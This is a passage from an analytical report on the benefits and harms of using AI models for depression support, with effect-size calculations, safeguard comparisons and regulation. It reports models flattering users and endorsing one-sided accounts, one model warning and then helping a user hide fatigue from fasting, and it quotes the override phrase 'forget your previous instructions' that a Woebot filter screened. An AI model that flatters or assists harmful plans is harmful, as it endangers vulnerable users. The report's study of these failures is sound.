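- They would improve by an average of about 1.9 points anyway. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, pooled 107 trials of digital programmes and found that the control groups improved by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks.
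- About 200 would see their score halve. The results of Karyotaki and colleagues imply that about 19% of the comparison groups did so.
- About 91 would reliably deteriorate.

People in the iCBT trials had an average PHQ-9 score of 14.2, near the top of the moderate range, so they were more unwell than many of the users in this example. The trials also lasted longer than a month, from 6 to 16 weeks. In a single month, fewer than 200 users would probably halve their scores, and fewer than 91 might deteriorate.

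### How many more people would improve

The low case assumes that the assistant has no effect, which is a realistic possibility. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had emotional conversations with the AI for a month differed in emotional health by only 0.01 standard deviations from people who had talked to it once. The middle case is 0.27, the effect of unguided iCBT, and the high case is 0.44, ChatGPT's effect on depression in the trial by Kuta and colleagues.

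To turn an average effect into a number of people, researchers need to know how many would have improved anyway. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested this formula:

share improved with help = Φ(*d* + Φ⁻¹(share improved without help))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ finds the point for a given share. The lowest 20% of the curve lies below −0.84. Adding an effect of 0.27 moves that point to −0.57, and 28.4% of the curve lies below −0.57. The number of people per thousand who halve their scores would therefore rise from 200 to 284.

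Furukawa and Leucht checked the formula against records from 4,278 people in schizophrenia drug trials. Its predictions fell within the observed range 97% of the time, compared with 56% for a rival method. Depression scores may behave differently, and Furukawa was testing a formula he had proposed.

| Per 1,000 people | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect | 0 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
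| Average extra improvement on the PHQ-9 | 0 points | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| People whose score halves | 200 | 284 | 344 |
| Extra people whose score halves | 0 | 84 | 144 |

The formula may underestimate the benefit. If 20% of people respond without a course, the odds ratio of 1.95 from the iCBT trials gives 128 extra responders per 1,000, compared with 84 from the formula. One possible reason is that people's scores before and after treatment are correlated, so changes vary less than the scores themselves and a small average gain pushes more people past the halfway mark.

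Halving the score is also a demanding standard. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, estimated how far the PHQ-9 score must fall before a patient is as likely as not to report feeling better. Among 1,122 patients in British trials of depression treatment, it was 3.7 points on average. If changes in scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.4, about 370 of the thousand users would improve that much without help, compared with about 475 in the middle case (105 more) and 545 in the high case.

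The average gain of 1.5 points is well below 3.7, so a typical user might not notice the assistant's contribution. Most users who felt better after a month would have felt better without the assistant.

### A rough pooling of the two ChatGPT trials

The middle case borrows its effect from courses, not assistants. Combining the two trials that compared ChatGPT with no help provides a check. In inverse-variance weighting, each result counts in proportion to its precision. The trial by Kuta and colleagues found an effect of 0.44 with a standard error of about 0.19. The results of Zhu and colleagues imply an effect of 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.16 if their groups were similar in size and spread:

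*d* = (0.44/0.19² + 0.17/0.16²) / (1/0.19² + 1/0.16²) ≈ 0.28

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.52, which would mean between 11 and 174 extra people with halved scores. Weighting the trials by the number of people assigned to each group gives 0.25 instead. This is a rough calculation, not a published meta-analysis.

The result is close to the 0.27 for unguided iCBT, but that comparison makes ChatGPT look better than it should. Both ChatGPT trials in effect used waiting lists, whereas the iCBT figure combines waiting lists with tougher comparisons. Against waiting lists alone, unguided iCBT had an advantage of 2.5 PHQ-9 points, compared with about 1.5 for ChatGPT.

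Dropout adds to the uncertainty, because the pooled effect would fall to about 0.21 if the ChatGPT users who left the trial by Kuta and colleagues got no benefit. Two trials are also too few to show how much results vary across settings. The confidence interval accounts only for chance within these trials, so a third trial with different people or another assistant could give a very different result.

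The same method gives an effect of about 0.14 for anxiety (−0.11 to 0.39), so the depression estimate should not be applied to anxiety. In *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, digital treatments clearly beat usual care only for depression and insomnia.

A better trial would need final scores from only about 215 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27.

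### How many would get worse

Unguided iCBT reduced the odds of reliable deterioration to 0.62 of their level without a course. If an assistant did the same, the calculation would be:

odds without help = 91/909 = 0.100

odds with help = 0.100 × 0.62 = 0.062

Odds of 0.062 correspond to about 58 people per 1,000. If the assistant offered no protection, the odds ratio would be 1.0 and the number would stay at 91.

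The middle case uses 0.79, which is halfway between these two on a ratio scale, and gives 73 people. Linardon and colleagues found the same value for apps. Halving the protection is a judgement that allows for the less consistent effects of open conversation.

If the assistant's effects vary widely between users, more people could get worse with it than with no help. The earlier forecast allowed for 11% of users, or 110 per 1,000, getting worse even while the average user benefits slightly. The plausible range therefore runs from 33 fewer people per 1,000 getting worse to 19 more, compared with no help.

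The starting rate matters nearly as much. Karyotaki and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 12% of people deteriorated under usual care. At that rate, the middle case would be 97 people instead of 73. If 6% would deteriorate in a month without help, the middle case would be 48.

### Severe harms need a limit, not an estimate

The evidence supports only an upper limit on the rate of first psychotic episodes or suicide attempts. The trial by Kuta and colleagues was too small to set a useful one.

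Larger sources put a lower upper limit on the rate of harm, but they are less comparable to general assistants used as therapists. A severe harm could have affected up to 1.4 people per 1,000 without appearing in the unguided iCBT trials. OpenAI's records show possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week. Over four weeks, that is 0.7 to 2.8 people per 1,000, depending on whether the same people show the signs each week. This range measures signs of illness rather than harm caused by ChatGPT, and such signs are probably more common among distressed users than among users in general.

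A few people per 1,000 over a month is a reasonable working upper limit for adults with mild to moderate symptoms. The true number could be far lower, and an assistant could also prevent some of these events. Subtracting this limit from the 84 people who improve would make no sense, because one halved depression score does not cancel out one suicide attempt.

### Compared with a doctor, a friend or a therapist

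Many people who don't use an assistant get help elsewhere. Unguided courses were only about 0.16 standard deviations better than usual care. With an effect that size, 48 extra people would halve their scores, instead of 84. ChatGPT might do worse. The courses' advantage was 1.6 points smaller against usual care than against waiting lists, and a drop that large would eliminate ChatGPT's pooled advantage of 1.5 points.

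Tong, Ho and colleagues dispute that being on a waiting list slows recovery. They argue that waiting does no harm, because people on waiting lists for digital programmes still improved by 0.29 standard deviations. But those people might have improved more if they had not been waiting.

No trial has compared an assistant with a friend on depression scores. The closest evidence comes from studies of companion chatbots and loneliness. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), one study found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and better than writing a journal, watching YouTube or talking to a task-based AI assistant. In another, texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

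If a stranger can match or beat a chatbot built for company, a good friend may well do better than a general assistant. Someone who would otherwise have talked to that friend could get no benefit from the assistant, or end up worse off. For someone with nobody to talk to at midnight, the comparison with no help is more relevant.

Kuta and colleagues cite typical effects of 0.11 to 0.61 for psychotherapy. At 0.61, therapy would halve the scores of 408 people per 1,000, 125 more than the assistant would in the middle case. At 0.11, it would halve the scores of 52 fewer people than the assistant. These effects come from different trials with different comparison groups, so they give only a sense of scale. Still, they suggest that replacing good therapy with an assistant would be a poor choice for most people.

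### If the assistant changes who seeks other help

An assistant can lead people towards other care or away from it. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, attendance at psychotherapy rose by about 5 percentage points. The number of extra people whose scores halved would rise from 84 to about 90 if 50 of the 1,000 users started effective therapy because of the assistant, and fall to about 73 if 50 gave up such therapy for the assistant. Assuming therapy has an effect of 0.61, about 40% of users would have to give it up for the assistant before the average benefit disappeared.

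The average is a poor measure of this risk because only the people who gave up therapy would bear the loss, and they may also be among the most unwell.

Some evidence suggests that preferences move in this direction. Shi and colleagues found that 28 days of conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. In their shorter experiments, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had wanted a human. Nobody has yet measured how often such a change in preference leads someone to cancel an appointment.

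Friendships displaced by AI are harder to count. When Zhao and colleagues asked people how two weeks without AI had changed their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to other people for help they would have sought from AI. The participants had mostly used AI for practical tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about people who use it mainly for emotional support.

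### More severe symptoms and longer use

Initial severity did not significantly change the effect of unguided iCBT on depression or deterioration. But the same average gain means less to someone who is severely depressed. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found that the improvement patients need before they feel better rises from zero points for very mild depression to 14 points for the most severe. Severely depressed people may also be less likely to halve their scores in a month without help. If 10% did so rather than 20%, an effect of 0.27 would produce 56 extra responders per thousand users instead of 84.

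The limit on severe harm would also have to be higher for people who have frequent suicidal thoughts than for people with mild symptoms, given the increase in self-harm among patients offered the online skills course.

Over longer periods, more people improve on their own, which leaves less room for an assistant to help. In the analysis by Tong, Ho and colleagues, control groups had improved by 0.55 standard deviations after 9 to 24 weeks and by 0.81 after 25 to 48 weeks. A month with an assistant may therefore only hasten some recoveries that would have happened anyway. The Mexican trial is more encouraging, because its app group was still 0.25 standard deviations ahead after six months.

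The one-month estimates of benefits and harms do not apply to someone who talks to an assistant for hours a day, and it would be a mistake to multiply either by twelve to get a yearly figure.

### Whether trials of GPT-4o apply to newer models

Participants in the trial by Kuta and colleagues used ChatGPT between November 2024 and early 2025, mostly GPT-4o. People who open an assistant in late 2026 are talking to newer models, and there is little evidence on those. The 2026 review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found only ten studies in which language models gave or simulated treatment support. Five of these used written case descriptions, and only four followed people forward in time.

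Clinicians found fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is one reason to expect newer models to do better. If, in the middle case, the assistant prevents deterioration in 33 people and causes it in 15 others through undesirable replies, 73 people deteriorate in total. If a newer model caused half as many cases, the total would fall to about 65. This calculation assumes that undesirable replies make people worse, which has not been tested.

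Other findings suggest that a better model may not help people more. Du and colleagues could not show that generative chatbots reduced depression more than scripted ones, although the two kinds differ far more technically than two generations of ChatGPT do. The trial by Zhu and colleagues appears to have begun in 2026, judging by its registration number, so its participants probably used a newer model than GPT-4o. ChatGPT had a smaller effect in that trial than in the earlier one, but the trials also differed in language, length and participants, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

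A newer model can also keep old faults or add new ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, still endorsed people's one-sided accounts in a sizeable share of its replies. If newer assistants are more pleasant to talk to and remember more, people may use them for longer than anyone did in the trials.

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a result holds for a different model. They designed their experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 to repeat the one with GPT-4o. In the combined results, people's ratings of AI support depended on whether they had chosen it, so some reactions may depend more on the user than on the model. But the experiments measured people's opinions of a five-minute conversation, not their symptoms.

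The evidence justifies a wider range around the estimate for newer models than the trials alone would, but it doesn't justify moving the middle estimate up or down. The wider range is especially justified for deterioration, where a small change in how often a model gives bad advice could matter more than its average helpfulness.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how much changing each one alone shifts the middle estimate of 84 extra people with halved scores.

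| Assumption | Values tried | Extra people per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant replaces | Effective psychotherapy (0.61) to no help | −125 to 84 |
| Size of the effect | 0 to 0.44 | 0 to 144 |
| Share who would improve anyway | 10% to 40% | 56 to 107 |
| How improvement is counted | Bell-curve formula to the iCBT odds ratio | 84 to 128 |
| Missing answers in the trial by Kuta and colleagues | No benefit to similar benefit, using the pooled effect | 64 to 87 |
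| Effect on therapy attendance | 50 people give it up to 50 people start | 73 to 90 |

The table omits the model's version because nobody has measured how it affects symptoms. Two factors influence the deterioration estimate most, by about the same amount. The estimate ranges from 58 to 110 people depending on how much the assistant's effect varies between users, and from 48 to 97 depending on how many would get worse without it.

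Larger trials would mainly narrow the estimate in the second row. The first row depends on each user's circumstances. The same conversation could leave someone with no other help clearly better off, and someone who cancels a therapy appointment to have it worse off.

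## Safeguards that made a difference

A company can control the safeguards around a conversation, though not what help the user would otherwise have sought. Randomized trials support regular contact with a human guide, structured therapeutic content, and limits on how much a model flatters users or acts like a friend. The evidence for crisis detection, filters and staff review is weaker. Several trials with good results included them, but those trials didn't compare the same chatbot with and without them.

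### Safeguards with evidence from random assignment

Adding a human guide to an online course lowers PHQ-9 scores by about 0.8 points, mainly among people who start at 10 or above. To add guides to a general assistant, a company would need a plan for the guide to support, the user's permission to share part of the conversation, and a large staff. If a guide spent ten minutes a week on each user, a million users would need about 667,000 hours of guides' time over four weeks. The company could reduce these hours by offering a guide only to people who score 10 or above.

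Limits on friendliness have much smaller downsides. In the month-long trial of Llama models, friendlier versions increased users' attachment without improving their emotional health, so a company could make its assistant less like a friend without an obvious loss of benefit. The three-week trial of sycophantic replies also supports restraint. The company would have to measure attachment after several weeks to choose how friendly to make the assistant, because users like the friendlier versions most at the start.

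An assistant can be both warm and safe. In the tests by Lalwani and Salam, only the instruction to strongly validate users made replies less safe, lowering the average score for not endorsing or assisting harmful behaviour from 1.44 to 1.06 out of 2. In some of these replies, the model gave a warning and then helped anyway, so a filter that checked only for a warning would have passed them. For example, one user planned a three-day water fast and wanted to hide their low energy at work. The model briefly mentioned blood sugar and electrolytes, then spent the rest of the reply on how to manage the fast and hide the fatigue.

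Nancy, the counselling chatbot with structured content, reduced depression more than ChatGPT did in a trial. This supports using structured content, but the trial compared whole products, so the structure may not explain all of the difference. An assistant could offer some structure by helping a user plan one activity and asking about it next time.

### Symptom questionnaires that lead to action

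Supported online courses often include a regular symptom check. *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* describes a course for people with prolonged grief in which participants answered a question about suicidal thoughts every week. Psychologists phoned anyone who scored 4 or more on that question or showed signs of getting worse. If necessary, they referred the person to emergency psychiatric care or helped them write a safety plan listing warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact.

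Other researchers use participants' early answers to predict who will not improve. *Objectively measured cognitive function in insomnia patients with and without comorbid depression* describes a nine-week insomnia course in which therapists saw these predictions and could intensify treatment. In *Randomized controlled trial on feedback-informed internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with depression*, an algorithm identified at-risk adolescents in the third week. The researchers planned to give a random half of them extra chats, phone calls, reminders or shorter modules, but could not recruit enough participants to test this.

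Such checks are needed because an estimated 30% to 60% of people do not improve significantly after psychological treatment and 5% to 10% get worse, according to figures cited in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*. But if everyone starts on light support and gets more later, people who need intensive treatment must first go through a lighter one that fails, as *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure* points out.

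A general assistant could easily ask the nine PHQ-9 questions every week, with the user's consent. Interpreting the answers takes more care. Measurement error alone puts about 2.5% of unchanged people above the threshold for reliable deterioration at any one check. Over 12 weekly checks, up to a quarter of unchanged people could cross it at least once:

1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26

Requiring two high scores in a row would remove many of these false alarms but would add a week's delay. Arranging for a person to receive the result is harder. In the grief course, a high score led to a call from a psychologist, whereas an assistant without staff would only send another automated message.

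### Screening at entry

The 23 studies that Taher and colleagues reviewed reduced risk mainly by excluding high-risk people. The researchers found that six of the programmes were being offered to patients or the public. All six came with a statement of who they were and were not intended for, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone was still reviewing their safety.

Exclusion keeps the number of emergencies in a trial low, but it doesn't help the people turned away. It would suit a general assistant even less, because someone refused help with low mood could still use the assistant to write an email. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) gave the PHQ-9 to 650 US adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety before they used the wellness chatbot Sona. A strict exclusion rule would have turned away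 the 20.5% who reported some thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks.

Screening would be more useful as a way to decide what help to offer. When a conversation turned to mental health, the assistant could ask a few questions and direct people with severe symptoms towards human care while continuing to talk to them.

### The filters in the generative Woebot

In Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience*, the 81 people with the generative version of Woebot never dealt with the language model directly. Each message passed through several checks:

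1. A classifier looked for clear intent to harm oneself or others. If it found any, the message did not go to the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The program steered these users back to the exercise.
3. The language model received the remaining messages with fixed rules. It was not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words.
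4. A filter from the company hosting the model screened the message and the reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm. The program then checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no replies that broke the rules. None of the 2,207 replies in the trial broke them either. The only undesirable replies were the one about a hangover and three in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish.

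This is a good record, but the trial compared a generative chatbot with a scripted one and didn't test the generative one without filters, so nobody knows how many bad replies the model would have produced on its own. The conditions were also easy, because the researchers excluded people with suicidal plans or a suicide attempt in the past year, and users saw an average of 27 generated replies each, mostly within short exercises. Therabot's users sent about ten times as many messages.

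General assistants could adopt the first and last checks. They could not restrict users to one topic, because people also want help with cooking and spreadsheets. A list of banned words would block legitimate questions from nurses, novelists and worried parents.

### Why instructions are not enough

In the GPT-4o advice trial, instructions that stressed safety did not detectably reduce the model's harmful replies, but a separate filter caught some of them. Instructions can still matter when a model would otherwise refuse to talk, as in the small Afghan pilot.

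*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among 21 purpose-built chatbots. HopeBot relied on instructions to GPT-3.5. When testers sent it messages from a simulated suicidal user, it offered general reassurance instead of emergency care. Another team's program checked for high-risk topics first, and if it found one, it bypassed ChatGPT and showed a prewritten reply with crisis lines.

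A separate filter still works when the model ignores its instructions, but it can miss things, particularly hints spread over several messages. The review can't show how much safer filters make a chatbot, because the teams tested different products in different ways, and only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events.

### Staff who read conversations

Therabot had the closest supervision. Clinicians monitored all its replies, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 people given Therabot. The trial's good results therefore came from a chatbot that clinicians supervised. Heinz told DHInsights that no generative AI agent is ready to work in mental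 health entirely on its own.

Having staff read every reply would be very expensive for a general assistant. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages in four weeks. If a million people did the same and staff spent ten seconds on each reply, the work would take about 722,000 hours. Giving every user ten minutes a week with a coach over the same four weeks would take slightly less time, and coaching has much better evidence behind it.

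The company behind Mindsurf, the app in the Mexican trial, uses a cheaper method. Angelucci and colleagues explain that its AI agent draws only on vetted psychological material and redirects other requests. When asked for a recipe, it declined and described the principles of a healthy diet. If it detects a risk of self-harm, it encourages the user to contact an emergency number, a helpline or the emergency contact she named at registration. Staff members check flagged conversations for false alarms and read samples of the rest for dangers the software missed. The developers also regularly test the agent with harmful or unusual messages.

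Reading a sample of conversations is the most transferable part of this system, because it lets a company estimate how often its detection fails. It can't protect everyone whose conversation isn't in the sample. The Mexican trial tested the app as a whole, so its good results don't show what this review contributed.

Kai's human team also relies on alerts instead of reading everything. We don't know how much this contributed to Kai's results, because every student with access to Kai had the same protection.

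### What happened when clinicians called

Glasner and colleagues provide the most detailed account of an on-call team. Clinicians received an alert if a Sona user reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. From July 2026, they also received one if a language model found signs of suicidal thinking or imminent harm in a finished conversation. A clinician then tried to reach the person and asked a short set of standard questions about suicide.

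| | First group (April 2026) | Second group (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) over about a month |
| Average time until a clinician tried to make contact | 11 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| Completed assessments | 22 | 71 |
| Assessments that found current suicidal thoughts | 0 | 1 |

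Detecting risk was easier than reaching people. Clinicians had somewhat more success reaching people in the second group, perhaps because they could also send text messages, but most people with an alert still never spoke or wrote to a clinician. Of the 71 assessments in that group, 30 found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt, and 40 found recent thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts. In the remaining assessment, the person described a concrete plan. A clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police visited. The person denied intending suicide and stayed at home.

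The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm. It does show that a company would have to provide clinicians on weekends as well as at night. The study's clinicians didn't cover weekends, when 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived. The software read each conversation only after it had ended, so the chatbot's own reply still had to be safe.

Most products offer only a phone number or a link, which few people may use. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test on the Dutch helpline's website. Although 70% have severe suicidal thoughts, fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

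Researchers are trying to close this gap by asking people what holds them back. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does this with fixed rules, described in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. If someone feared that a call would bring the police, for example, such a tool could explain what normally happens. A general assistant could easily do the same.

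Even a successful referral has limits. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* concludes that text services staffed by people reduce young people's distress in the short term, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

### False alarms, privacy and people who leave

In a test on conversations that clinical experts had labelled, Sona's software flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without signs of a crisis. That is excellent accuracy, but false alarms would still outnumber real ones in a large general population. Suppose OpenAI ran software this accurate once a week on all 1.2 billion users, 0.15% of whom show signs of suicidal planning:

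correct flags = 1.2 billion × 0.0015 = 1.8 million

false alarms = 1.198 billion × 2/309 ≈ 7.8 million

About four in five flags would be wrong. Checking only conversations about personal problems would reduce these false alarms, as would a second automated check before a person gets involved.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Showing a helpline number wastes a few seconds, while a police visit can frighten someone and put them off asking for help again. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert, but the clinicians who reviewed the alerts found that none justified a phone call. The study excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so alerts would probably be more common and more serious in ordinary use.

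Acting only on alerts saves a great deal of staff time. In a month, conversations with the 650 people in Sona's second group triggered 50 alerts. At that rate, a million similar users would trigger about 77,000. If each alert took half an hour, staff would spend about 38,000 hours on them, roughly a twentieth of the time needed to read every reply.

Loss of privacy is a more awkward drawback, because many people confide in an assistant so that nobody they know will hear. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven users who had triggered an alert. They generally welcomed the contact but were surprised by it, even when they remembered the app's notice that a clinician might call. One was uncomfortable giving relatives' phone numbers to a stranger. All seven had agreed to an interview, so they may have been more positive than people who ignored the calls. Someone who dreads a call could stop mentioning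 suicidal thoughts, which would make the software less useful and the chatbot's replies less suitable.

Safeguards can also end a conversation that someone needs. The chatbot Clare blocks further use after it detects a safety concern. Therabot lets the user continue and tries to help with the crisis, according to Crisis Now. Blocking prevents further bad replies but may leave a person alone during a crisis.

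Many Sona users kept using the chatbot after an alert. Of the 99 people in the second group whom clinicians never reached, 55 had at least one more conversation with it. For some of them, the chatbot may have been the only help they accepted. The study can't show whether the alerts made the others stop, because some would have stopped anyway.

### What the companies offer

The large assistant companies have mostly worked on detection, referral and better replies. In its October 2025 document on sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it had made crisis hotlines easier to find, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts about acute distress, although OpenAI and outside testers disagree about how reliably the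 alerts work.

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a classifier scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays a banner with crisis services. Google's published guidelines for Gemini rule out instructions for suicide or self-harm. That rule limits what Gemini may produce but doesn't by itself connect a distressed user with anyone.

These measures resemble the filters in the Woebot trial more than the staffing behind Therabot or Kai. The companies mostly evaluate them by grading replies, so the results can't show whether users do better.

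### Laws and regulators

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it may have little effect on an assistant that people use as a therapist even though the company does not offer it as one.

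California instead regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Since January 2026, their operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

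California's reports will give researchers the referral count they now lack, but that count will not show how many people followed the referrals or were safer as a result. Neither California nor New York requires companies to have a clinician contact the user.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. A general assistant that makes no such claim can fall outside these rules even if millions use it for depression. The FDA's digital health advisers, whose recommendations are not binding, discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the advisers stressed monitoring products after release, defining adverse events specific to AI, and providing ways to pass people in crisis to a human.

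Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also considers a product's intended purpose. Its guidance on digital mental health products covers safety and the reporting of adverse events, but Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that it needs adapting for AI that talks with users without supervision.

### The tested safeguards that assistants still lack

The safeguards that companies have adopted are mostly not the ones with the best evidence.

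| Safeguard | Evidence | General assistants in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular human support | Random assignment; small average benefit, larger in more severe depression | Missing |
| Structured therapeutic content | Random assignment of whole products | Usually only if the user asks |
| Limits on friendliness and agreement | Random assignment; less attachment with no clear loss of emotional health | Partial; companies test replies, not users' attachment over time |
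| Symptom questionnaires with escalation | Common in therapist-supported courses; separate effect uncertain | Missing |
| Filters separate from the model | Present in trials that went well | In use |
| Staff review of conversations | Present in trials that went well | Limited |
| Clinicians who contact users at risk | Feasible with Sona; effect on harm unknown | Missing as a routine service |

A company could combine two of the missing safeguards at moderate cost by asking willing users about their symptoms every week and offering a coach to those who get worse. If about 7% of a million users got worse, the middle estimate, coaching them for ten minutes a week would take at most 47,000 hours over four weeks, compared with 667,000 hours for coaching everyone. Researchers could test this by offering a coach to a random half of the users whose symptom scores had worsened.
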